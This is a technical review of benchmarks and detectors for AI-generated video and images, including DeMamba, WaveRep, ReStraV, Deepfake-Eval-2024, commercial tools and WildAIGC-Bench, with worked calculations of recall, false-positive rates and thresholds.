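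To save more space, the encoder smooths away fine detail. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) compared the frequency spectra of generated videos before and after compression. Before compression, the spectra had the peaks that generators typically leave, both within frames and along the time axis. Compression removed all the peaks along the time axis and most of those within frames, though some diagonal ones survived. It also added horizontal and vertical peaks to both authentic and generated videos.

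### GenVideo and DeMamba

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *DeMamba*, introduced GenVideo, the first dataset for detecting generated video with more than a million clips:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic clips | 1,213,511 from Kinetics-400 and Youku-mPLUG | 10,000 from MSR-VTT |
| Generated clips | About 1.08 million from ten sources, including Pika, OpenSora and Stable Video Diffusion | 8,588 from ten other sources, including Gen2, HotShot and Sora |

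Their detector, DeMamba, takes eight frames, shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels and passes them to XCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted for video. XCLIP turns each frame into a grid of features, which DeMamba divides into four zones. In each zone, a sequence model called Mamba goes through the features position by position and frame by frame, and updates a running state $h$:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

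Here $x_t$ is the current feature and $y_t$ is the output. If all the quantities are single numbers, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$, a steady input of 1, 1, 1 gives outputs of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while a flickering input of 1, 0, 1 gives 1, 0.5 and 1.25. The output therefore depends on earlier frames as well as the current one. DeMamba averages the outputs in each zone, adds an average of all the XCLIP features, and computes one score for the whole clip.

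On the ten unseen sources, adding DeMamba to XCLIP raised average recall from 84.4% to 93.9%. Recall was 100% on three sources and 98% on Sora, but 65% on HotShot. Training DeMamba on a single generator instead of ten gave an average recall between 74% and 81%, depending on the generator.

The recall and F1 scores imply that DeMamba flagged about 58 of the 10,000 authentic clips, a false-positive rate of 0.6%. DeMamba caught 55 of the 56 Sora clips, but its F1 on that set was only 0.647 because it produced about as many false positives as correct detections.

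Further H.264 compression lowered DeMamba's average precision only from 97.1% to 96.0%. Strong JPEG compression of the frames lowered it to 76.3%, although recall stayed at 93%, so the compression must have mostly worsened the scores of authentic clips.

DeMamba's frame sampling may also create a shortcut. It takes two frames per second from clips of three seconds or longer, but four per second from two-second clips. The authentic clips all last at least five seconds, while more than 400,000 of the training fakes last two. Sampled frames are therefore half a second apart in authentic clips and often a quarter of a second apart in fakes, so a network could learn to treat small changes between frames as a sign of generation. DeMamba cannot have relied on this alone, since its lowest recall was on HotShot, whose clips last only one second.

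### Combining frame scores

Many other detectors score each frame separately and then have to combine the scores. Averaging works well if the whole video is generated, as in GenVideo, but it can hide a short generated section in an authentic video. Suppose that 10% of the frames are fake and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The mean is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18,$$

so the video passes at a threshold of 0.5.

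Taking the highest frame score would catch it, but false alarms then add up. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of authentic frames, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one frame of an authentic 300-frame video is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

At 30 frames per second, it would flag 95% of authentic ten-second videos if errors in different frames were independent. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. If the 300 frames behaved like 30 independent groups, for example, the figure would be 26%.

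A compromise is to average only the highest-scoring tenth of the frames. The partly fake video then scores 0.9, while an authentic video with three stray false alarms scores 0.18. But this rule is vulnerable to runs of errors. If half a second of video (15 frames) wrongly scores 0.9, the average reaches 0.5.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a commercial detector that samples about 16 frames, scores them in groups, and gives more weight to the groups with the most confident scores. Sampling saves computation, but it may miss a short generated section that falls between the sampled frames.

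### Training on traces that survive

Corvi and colleagues' detector, now usually called WaveRep, does not use motion. It scores up to 64 frames separately, averages the scores and converts the average into a probability. The training method is new and steers the network towards the diagonal patterns that survive compression.

The researchers started with 1,700 authentic videos and used the videos' captions to generate 1,700 fakes with one model, Pyramid Flow. They made another 1,700 fakes with the same content as the originals by passing the authentic videos through Pyramid Flow's encoder and decoder. All the fakes went through H.264 compression, like the authentic videos.

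A program then splits frames into frequency bands. For two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$\text{low} = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \text{high} = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}.$$

The low-frequency part keeps the overall brightness, and the high-frequency part keeps the changes in it. The program makes this split along rows and columns, then splits the low-frequency part again until it has 16 bands. In some training fakes, it replaces low-frequency, horizontal or vertical bands with those of the matching authentic video. It never replaces the diagonal bands at middle and high frequencies, so only the traces in those bands are sure to remain in every fake.

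Most of the improvement came from the reconstructed videos. On four generators, they raised balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 88.2%, and replacing bands raised it further to 91.8%. AUC rose only from 0.947 to 0.987 over both steps. As with B-Free, much of the benefit came from a better-placed threshold.

Corvi and colleagues compared WaveRep with DeMamba and with DMID, an older image detector that they retrained on Pyramid Flow videos. The first five rows show recall when the threshold allows a 5% false-positive rate:

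| Test videos | DeMamba | DMID, retrained | WaveRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 22.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| FLUX | 22.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Allegro | 21.3% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 88.7% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| All 15 generators | 74.4% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| All 15, balanced accuracy at 0.5 | 84.0% | 83.8% | 94.3% |

DeMamba's balanced accuracy averaged 96% on the eight older generators, which come from GenVideo's test set, but 70% on the seven newer ones. The retrained DMID found almost as many fakes as WaveRep when each had a suitable threshold. WaveRep's clear advantage was that the usual threshold needed no adjustment.

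All three image detectors in the comparison also did better than the three video detectors after retraining on Pyramid Flow. This suggests that the video detectors gained little from analysing several frames together. DeMamba may have done worse partly because it shrinks frames, whereas WaveRep crops them and so keeps their fine detail.

### Measuring how a video moves

Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, took the opposite approach with a detector called ReStraV, which relies on change over time. It takes 24 frames from two seconds of video and passes them through the encoder DINOv2. Each frame becomes a long list of numbers $z_i$, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the video becomes a path through that space. ReStraV measures the length of each step and the angle by which the path turns:

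$$d_i = \lVert z_{i+1}-z_i\rVert, \qquad \theta_i = \arccos\frac{(z_{i+1}-z_i)\cdot(z_{i+2}-z_{i+1})}{d_i\,d_{i+1}}.$$

In two dimensions, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has an angle of 0 degrees. If the third point is (1, 1), the angle is 90 degrees. The paths of authentic videos turned less on average than those of generated ones. A small network classifies each video from 21 numbers: the first few step lengths and angles, and the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the lengths and of the angles.

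ReStraV was 94.2% accurate on videos from five generators it had trained on. Trained only on older generators, it was 80.1% accurate on Sora. On 200 clips from Veo 3, Google's video generator, and 200 authentic ones, its accuracy was 83.2% and its F1 was 0.851. These figures imply that ReStraV caught about 96% of the Veo 3 clips but wrongly flagged about 30% of the authentic ones. At those rates, if 2% of uploads were fake, only about 6% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

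Part of ReStraV's success may also come from frame rates. It needs 12 frames per second, so it repeats some frames when a clip has fewer, and each repeat gives a step of length zero. In GenVidBench, another large benchmark, the authentic clips run at 30 frames per second and most of the generated ones at 8 to 10, so only the fakes contain repeats. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip at 8 frames per second, the AUC of a simple classifier they trained on ReStraV's measurements fell from 0.85 to 0.60. When they replaced those measurements with the score from WaveRep's released detector, the AUC was still 0.97.

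Internò and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. ReStraV was 90.9% accurate on Pika but more than 98% accurate on VideoCrafter2 and ModelScope. In GenVideo, Pika's clips run at 24 frames per second, while clips from the other two generators run at 8.

Other motion-based detectors have similar problems. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which three of four did no better than chance after researchers balanced the test clips. Motion-based detectors also need enough movement to measure. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) presents a detector that compares frames after compensating for motion. Its AUC was 0.895 on clips with fast motion but 0.701 on clips with little motion.

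### When the authentic videos change

Converting all videos to one format does not remove every shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) introduced the benchmark AIGVDBench and converted all its clips to H.264 to remove such shortcuts. But Cakiroglu and colleagues could still separate its authentic and generated clips with an AUC of 0.997 using only the counts of I-, P- and B-frames. Detectors do not normally receive these counts, but the differences in length, frame rate and encoding behind them can also affect the frames.

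To measure the effect on false alarms, they set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the authentic clips in its training benchmark. They then applied it to authentic clips from other collections:

| Detector | Training benchmark | AIGVDBench | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | GenVidBench | 7% | 7% | 3% | 27% |
| WaveRep | AIGVDBench | 6% | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| ReStraV | GenVidBench | 5% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
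| ReStraV | AIGVDBench | 5% | 90% | 10% | 12% |

The way the videos were processed explains the worst figures. GenVideo distributes MSR-VTT at 3 frames per second, so most of the frames that ReStraV uses are repeats. DVF's authentic videos use an older format, MPEG-4, and WaveRep flagged at most 6% of them after they were converted to H.264. The researchers got these results by refitting classifiers to each detector's output or measurements, so the released detectors may behave differently.

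Choosing a new threshold using authentic videos from the new collection brings the false-positive rate back to about 5%. With the new threshold, WaveRep still caught 93% of the fakes on average in tests between GenVidBench and AIGVDBench, but ReStraV caught only 22%.

WaveRep has the strongest results here, but not all of them are on unseen generators. Two of the four generators used to train its released version are among the five that Cakiroglu and colleagues used from AIGVDBench.

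### Newer generators and shared copies

Standard video classifiers can drop to chance on a new generator. The usual test on the AIGVDBench benchmark trains detectors on Open-Sora alone. On this benchmark, the classifier MViTv2 had an AUC of 1.000 on Open-Sora but 0.487 on Wan 2.1, and it averaged 0.662 over 20 test sets. *MotionPhys* (2026) follows the same training setup, but its detector checks whether movement in a video is physically consistent. It was 78.5% accurate on another benchmark, GenBuster++, the best result in the paper's comparison.

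How someone uses a generator also affects detection. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests multimodal language models fine-tuned to detect generated video. Their average recall was 70.5% on videos made from text, 42.7% when the generator also received a first frame, and 28.3% when it received both the first and last frames. In another comparison, simulated sharing on social media apparently reduced recall from 46.0% to 1.4%, as the models labelled almost everything authentic. All five assigned human reviewers judged 633 of the generated clips to be real.

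Regular retraining may help with new generators. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of their employer's detector on videos from generators that the oldest version had not been trained on, and the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936. But on user-reported videos, the detector's recall was only 24% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

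## Fakes that users reported in 2024: Deepfake-Eval-2024

The user-reported videos in that last test come from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images, video and audio that people suspected of being fake in 2024. Strangers made these fakes with tools of their own choosing, whereas in most of the benchmarks above, researchers made the fakes themselves and knew which tools they had used. Most of the files in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had also already circulated on social media.

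### Collecting and labelling

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered the material for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit service for checking suspicious media. The service opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the general public that September. Users pasted a link to a social media post, uploaded a file or tagged a bot on X. The researchers also added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated in corrections called Community Notes.

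Deepfake-Eval-2024 has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Fakes make up 47% of the 2,036 videos and 61% of the images.

The sample is hard because people tended to submit things they could not judge for themselves. Even the authentic items were usually submitted because someone found them suspicious, so a detector may raise more false alarms here than on ordinary uploads. The researchers kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces, which excludes scenes without people. Later collections built around news events can cover those scenes.

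Three experienced labellers and four machine learning interns labelled the material. They searched for the original source, read fact-checks by organisations such as Snopes and AFP, and looked for visible signs of AI. An image could count as fake if it had at least three such signs, for example waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled text. For videos, the main test was whether the lips matched the sound. They labelled an item fake if any part of it was AI-made, but labelled an authentic photograph real even if its caption was misleading.

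If the team could not decide, they labelled the item "unknown" and left it out. They did the same with ordinary Photoshop edits, such as a swapped sign. The collection is therefore of little use for studying traditional splices. It probably also lacks the most convincing fakes, which have no visible flaws and no traceable source.

The team leader then relabelled a random tenth of the data and disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of videos and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were over whether to label an item "unknown". One person chose "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1% of the videos and none of the images.

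### Public detectors before and after retraining

Chandra and colleagues tested three public video detectors and three public image detectors. They then retrained each one on 60% of the collection and tested it on the other 40%. UFD is Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier on fixed CLIP features. The table shows AUCs:

| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
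| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

By these figures, the average AUC fell by 41% for video and 45% for images. Chandra and colleagues report a 50% fall for video, which does not match their own table. It would be correct if GenConViT's AUC were 0.37 instead of 0.63. An AUC of 0.37 would also fit the paper's statements that no public detector exceeded 0.58 and that retraining raised the video AUCs by an average of 57.6%. Reading the scores in the wrong direction turns an AUC of 0.63 into 0.37, so these statements are probably left over from an earlier calculation. GenConViT's recall of 50% and false-positive rate of 31% are consistent with the 0.63 in the table.

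A percentage fall in AUC also understates the loss, because a detector that guesses still scores 0.5. The video detectors lost 89% of their margin above 0.5, and the image detectors lost 92%. The scores barely separate fakes from authentic items, so changing the threshold would not fix these detectors, as it would have in many of the earlier cases. UFD, for example, flagged 99.9% of the fake images and 99% of the authentic ones.

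Retraining clearly helped two of the video detectors, including GenConViT, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 75%. The image results are less clear, because the main table gives the retrained NPR an AUC of 0.73 and a supplementary table gives 0.55. UFD did not improve and still flagged every image. Its single trainable layer may be too simple for this material, or 1,200 training images may be too few. The retraining and test items come from the same year and sources, so the gains do not show how well a retrained detector would do on later fakes.

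### Which fakes the detectors missed

The researchers examined the errors by hand to find what the difficult items had in common. Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that a diffusion model seemed to have generated from scratch than on other videos. After retraining, the difference was 5%, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors had done worse on these videos because they had not been trained on similar ones.

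GenConViT's lower accuracy on fakes may also explain part of the original difference. It correctly classified 69% of authentic videos but only 50% of fakes, so any group containing only fakes would look harder than the rest of the collection, even if its fakes were no harder than the others.

Even after retraining, detectors were less accurate on videos that were only partly fake. On videos with both real and fake faces, accuracy was 31% lower than on other videos before retraining and 17% lower afterwards. Where the change was outside the face, for example to an object, a body or the location, the difference grew from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors are designed for fakes that involve the face and last for the whole video. A detector that analyses only the face can't detect a changed background, whatever data it is trained on.

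Retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with text overlays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Crowds and skin colour made no significant difference either. Only about 5% of the image errors involved text, and many had no visible feature that could explain them.

### Commercial tools

Chandra and colleagues also tested 14 commercial image and video models from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI. They used the versions available in December 2024, and the companies had not seen the test data. Under their contracts, the researchers could not say which company got which score. The last column of the table follows from the other figures and the numbers of fake and authentic items:

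| Tool | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool with the highest AUC | 82% | 0.90 | 99% | 71% | About 1% |
| Image tool with the highest accuracy | 86% | 0.88 | 97% | 79% | About 4% |
| Best video tool | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% | About 21% |

The less accurate image tool would be better for screening uploads. If 2% of uploads were fake and the authentic ones were like those in the collection, somewhat over half of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 30% for the other image tool and 7% for the video tool. The choice of company also matters a great deal for video, where the second- and third-best tools were 66% and 59% accurate.

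Chandra and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools lead mainly because they have better training data, since the retrained GenConViT came within three points of the best video tool's accuracy. Its AUC was slightly higher. But GenConViT had trained on about 1,200 videos from the same users and year as the test videos, labelled by the same people, and the companies had none of those videos. The result shows that suitable data can largely close the gap on video, but it doesn't show why the commercial tools were ahead.

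The evidence is even weaker for images. The best retrained image detector had an AUC of at most 0.73, well short of 0.90. The experiment cannot show whether the detector needed more data or a better design, but Zhou and colleagues' comparison of encoders trained on the same images showed that design can matter a lot.

A later test names the companies. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, ran commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated on social media. Only 32 of the images and 32 of the videos were authentic. The counts of false alarms below follow from the reported accuracies and miss rates:

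| Tool | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Authentic items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 93.5% | 0.958 | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not, images | 89.2% | 0.950 | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive, images | 83.6% | 0.945 | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not, video | 75.1% | 0.594 | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive, video | 44.5% | 0.780 | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |

Calling everything fake would be 86% accurate on these images and 82% on the videos. Only four of the nine image tools and none of the three video tools were more accurate than that. Hive's low accuracy on video comes from missed fakes. Lin and colleagues describe the 66% as authentic videos wrongly called fake, but the counts are inconsistent with that. With so few authentic items, the false-positive rates are very uncertain. Four of the image tools were less than 65% accurate, while several detection companies advertise accuracies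 above 98%.

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.966 on the images and 0.853 on the videos, higher than any of the commercial detectors. Lin and colleagues note that paid models of this kind can look things up online, which may help with political fakes that fact-checkers have already written about. On a different set of 100 deliberately difficult images, *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that commercial services did best, followed by general-purpose multimodal models and then most of the 24 open-source detectors.

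### The 90% human benchmark

None of the commercial tools that Chandra and colleagues tested reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers treat as a lower limit on human analysts' accuracy. They inferred this limit from the labellers' disagreement rate, which was below 10%, rather than measuring it.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since two people who follow the same rules can make the same mistakes. If each labeller were wrong on 5% of items, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on

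$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$$

of them. If they always made the same errors, they would never disagree, however often they were wrong.

The labellers could also look for the original video or read a fact-check, while a detector had only the file. But most of their disagreements involved the label "unknown", and the researchers removed items with that label before testing the detectors, so the labellers may well have been more than 90% accurate on the rest. The 90% figure is a reasonable target for a whole checking process, but it does not show how well people can judge these files by eye.

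Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, directly measured an investigator's accuracy on a different set of images. The investigator, who had law enforcement experience, judged 150 images with no aid except zooming in and was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for the best of three free AI classifiers. The investigator did far better than ordinary viewers in most of the experiments described earlier, but this is one person's result, and some of the fakes came from older generators such as StyleGAN3.

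### Continual retraining

Retraining once on fakes from 2024 leaves a detector out of date again when new generators appear. BitMind, the company behind the commercial video detector described earlier, tries to retrain continually through an open competition with payments to the winners. Miyachi and Uys describe how it works:

1. Some participants run image and video generators and submit the results. They earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors.
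2. Other participants check each fake's metadata and whether it matches the prompt. They refresh the pool of test material about every four hours.
3. A third group submits detectors. The competition scores them on fresh fakes, public benchmarks and a private test set, and the best detector in each round gets the whole reward.
4. BitMind trains the winning detector further, extends it and releases it as a dated version. That version stays fixed until the next release.

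The score for a submitted detector is

$$s = \left(M^{1.2} B^{1.8}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $M$ measures how good the verdicts are and $B$ measures how close the scores are to the correct labels. Higher is better for both. A detector with $M = 0.95$ and $B = 0.5$ gets 0.65, while one with 0.8 on both gets 0.8. The formula therefore penalises confident wrong answers, which were a common problem in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

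The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.915 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The best commercial tool from 2024 had an AUC of 0.90, which is within the margin of error, so Miyachi and Uys call this a tie. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fake images, and the commercial tool caught 71% at about the same rate, so the older tool may still be better for screening uploads.

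On video, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial tool, but its accuracy was lower, at 73% compared with 78%. At its usual threshold, it detected 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the authentic videos. The comparison is inexact because BitMind scored only 814 of the 2,036 videos. That number matches the 40% that Chandra and colleagues had set aside for testing retrained detectors, on which the retrained GenConViT had an AUC of 0.82. If these are the same videos, BitMind's detector did as well as GenConViT without deliberate training on this collection.

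Some of the videos or images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 may have been in BitMind's training data, because the company continually collects training material from the web, where these fakes had circulated. BitMind also uses files submitted by users to improve its model, according to its terms of use. Miyachi and Uys describe checks for overlap with several other benchmarks but do not mention this one.

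Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and ran the evaluation themselves. They took the other detectors' scores from published papers instead of rerunning them. The test code is public, but the weights of BitMind's detector are not. When the paper came out in July 2026, anyone could submit files to the version they tested through BitMind's paid or public interface.

To test whether updates help, they ran three successive versions of the detector on images from recent generators. The AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on other images from these generators, so the test measures how quickly the detector catches up with new generators, not how well it handles unfamiliar ones. The detector's design may also have changed between versions, so the new training data may not explain all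 of the improvement.

Another test ran the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months after its release. The model detected 92% of 16,068 images and 80% of 17,039 videos, and these rates changed little over three weeks. The test included no authentic items, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

Rettinger and colleagues included BitMind's public tool in a comparison they published in March 2026, before the April version existed. The tool was 68% accurate. It recognised 92% of the authentic images but caught only 52% of the fakes. Like the other two classifiers, it missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

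## Fakes from news events: WildAIGC-Bench

Deepfake-Eval-2024 depends on what users found suspicious, and all its images show photorealistic faces. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for fakes by following news events and online claims. The benchmark appeared in October 2026 and has 600 images made or edited with AI and 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects.

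Scheduled searches with GPT, Gemini and Qwen models cover news sites, fact-checking sites and social media. GPT screens the results and drafts a label for each image. Human reviewers then check the evidence about the image itself. This may be a statement by its creator, a visible watermark, the original photograph or a fact-checker's published finding. A false story is not enough to show that its image is fake, because many false stories use genuine photographs with the wrong date or place.

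WildAIGC-Bench did not use a detector to choose its images, so it does not favour fakes that a particular detector catches or misses. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families helped with the search and are also among the systems tested. Their role in the search probably had little effect on the scores, because the search was for documented cases and the models had access to the source page.

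This kind of search finds edits that a search for AI art would miss. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Another edit added a bus to a flyover in Mumbai so that it seemed stuck where the lanes narrow. The benchmark also includes some openly disclosed AI advertising, so not every image was meant to deceive.

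### What earlier collections favour

The fakes in the Chameleon collection come from online communities for AI art, and the authentic pictures come from the photography site Unsplash. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, showed each fake to two annotators and kept it only if both thought a camera could have taken it. These choices favour polished, high-resolution pictures that fool people, which are not necessarily the ones that fool detectors.

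Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) built WildRF, described in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, by searching Reddit, X and Facebook for hashtags such as #midjourney for fakes and #nofilter for authentic pictures. Most of the images come from Reddit. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) counts only 340 fakes from X and 160 from Facebook. The pictures have been through real platforms, and six detectors trained on ProGAN images averaged only 50.5% to 68.3% accuracy on them. However, searching for hashtags such as #midjourney misses fakes that people try to pass off as news, because they don't tag them that way.

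Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, selected images by account instead of by hashtag. Their ITW-SM collection has 5,000 fakes from accounts that openly post AI images and 5,000 authentic pictures from verified accounts. They removed screenshots and pictures with watermarks or a lot of text, which takes away easy clues but also makes the collection less like the posts in which misleading pictures often appear.

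Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, generated most of their fakes themselves. Their RRDataset has 10,000 fakes, of which 6,000 show wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects. The researchers sent one copy of every image through messaging and social apps two to six times, and made a second copy by scanning or photographing a printed or displayed version. Because they kept the original files, they could measure the effect of sharing separately. The detector SAFE's recall fell from 98.3% on the original files to 0.9% on the shared copies. However, scenes generated from prompts may differ from fakes that people make to support a particular story.

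The NTIRE 2026 challenge controlled its data even more tightly (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). The organisers wrote prompts based on web photographs, ran them through 42 generators and matched the fakes to the photographs in size and JPEG quality. They then distorted half of the test images. The winning entry combines several DINOv3 networks and had an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. All the fakes were generated from text, so the challenge does not test local edits. Two members of the winning team also worked on WildAIGC-Bench, but it does not test their winning detector.

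Another project collects training data from fact-checks. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used language models to pick out the AI images discussed in 3,841 articles, which produced 2,884 images. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 92% of the labels were correct. Some wrong labels may be tolerable in training, but they would make test scores hard to interpret. Training on these images along with some from recent generators raised the average accuracy of two detectors by 8 and 9 points.

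### Most visual detectors miss most of the fakes

Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems. Ten are visual detectors, which compute a score from the pixels. Six are multimodal language models trained to detect fakes, and eight are general-purpose multimodal models, which were asked for a verdict and a short reason. If a picture appeared inside a post, the main test cropped out the surrounding text.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
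|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| Specialist multimodal models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

Even the best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, missed four in ten fakes, and its lead over Kimi-K3 is within the margin of error. If 2% of uploads were fake, about 44% of the uploads it flagged would be fake, although this estimate rests on only ten false alarms.

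PE-518, the researchers' retrained version of Perception Encoder, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks but scored only 60.6% on WildAIGC-Bench. It had been trained on images from one of the eight, WildRF, but leaving WildRF out lowers the average only to 94.4%. On WildAIGC-Bench it still accepted almost all authentic photographs, but its recall, the share of fakes it detected, fell to 22.8% from an average of 92.7% on the other benchmarks.

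The next table compares its balanced accuracy on five collections with that of two detectors trained on photographs and reconstructions of them:

| Collection | Source of the fakes | PE-518 | B-Free | Dual Data Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | AI art communities | 90.9% | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| WildRF | Hashtags | 99.4% | 92.8% | 87.7% |
| ITW-SM | Accounts that post AI images | 91.3% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
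| RRDataset | Mostly prompts, followed by sharing or recapture | 90.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| WildAIGC-Bench | News events and claims | 60.6% | 66.6% | 64.6% |

B-Free and Dual Data Alignment scored only 5 to 7 points lower on WildAIGC-Bench than on RRDataset, so the simulated sharing and recapture in RRDataset were almost as hard for them as the fakes from news events. None of PE-518's results on the earlier collections indicated that its score would drop on WildAIGC-Bench.

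Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of realistic scenes, local edits and damage from sharing. The overall scores cannot show how much each contributes.

### Whether a different threshold would help

The visual detectors all used a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit these images. But the threshold cannot fully explain their poor results, because AUC, which does not depend on it, also fell for all ten. PE-518's AUC fell from an average of 0.986 on the other benchmarks to 0.566, and B-Free's fell from 0.923 to 0.747.

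PE-518's AUC is lower than its balanced accuracy, which is unusual and says something about the fakes it missed. The 22.8% of fakes that it flagged scored higher than at least 98.3% of the photographs, so they contribute between 0.224 and 0.228 to the AUC. The other 77.2% contribute the rest. If $q$ is the probability that a missed fake scores higher than a random photograph, then

$$0.566 \approx 0.226 + 0.772\,q, \qquad q \approx 0.44.$$

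PE-518 therefore detects about a fifth of the fakes easily, but scores most of the others no higher than authentic photographs. Lowering its threshold would, on the whole, add false alarms faster than detections. For B-Free, the same calculation gives about 0.61, so a lower threshold could catch some more fakes but would also cause more false alarms.

The general-purpose models gave only a verdict, without a score, so they have no AUC. They can still be compared with detectors that have similar false-positive rates. Kimi-K3 and B-Free each wrongly flagged 20 of the 638 real photographs, but Kimi-K3 caught 57.3% of the fakes and B-Free caught 36.3%. Kimi-K3's advantage over B-Free therefore does not come from a lower threshold for calling an image fake.

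### Fakes that nearly every system missed

For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 systems labelled the image real. For 96 of those, at least three quarters of the systems in each of the three groups did so, and eight fakes were labelled real by all 24 systems. The widely missed images include edits and complete scenes, such as an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper.

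Different kinds of system also make different mistakes. Gemini-3.8-Flash detected 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, and B-Free detected 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Flagging every image that either Gemini or B-Free classified as fake would raise recall to 73.2%. The false-positive rate would be between 3.1% and 4.7%, depending on how much their false positives overlap, and balanced accuracy would be 84% to 85%.

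This pair works well because both systems raise few false alarms. Most other pairs are less useful. Adding a visual detector to a general-purpose model raised balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 cases. The median pair gained 9.4 points of recall, but its false-positive rate rose by 9.0 points.

### Removing captions and watermarks

For 126 fakes, the benchmark has both the file as found online, often a post or collage, and a crop of the picture itself. Cropping lowered the average recall of the general-purpose models by 12.8 points and raised that of the visual detectors by 5.0 points. The researchers looked at what each crop had removed:

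| Removed from the image | Fakes | Change for general-purpose models, points | Change for visual detectors, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of AI generation, such as a watermark | 25 | −23.0 | +3.6 |
| Text about the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.0 |

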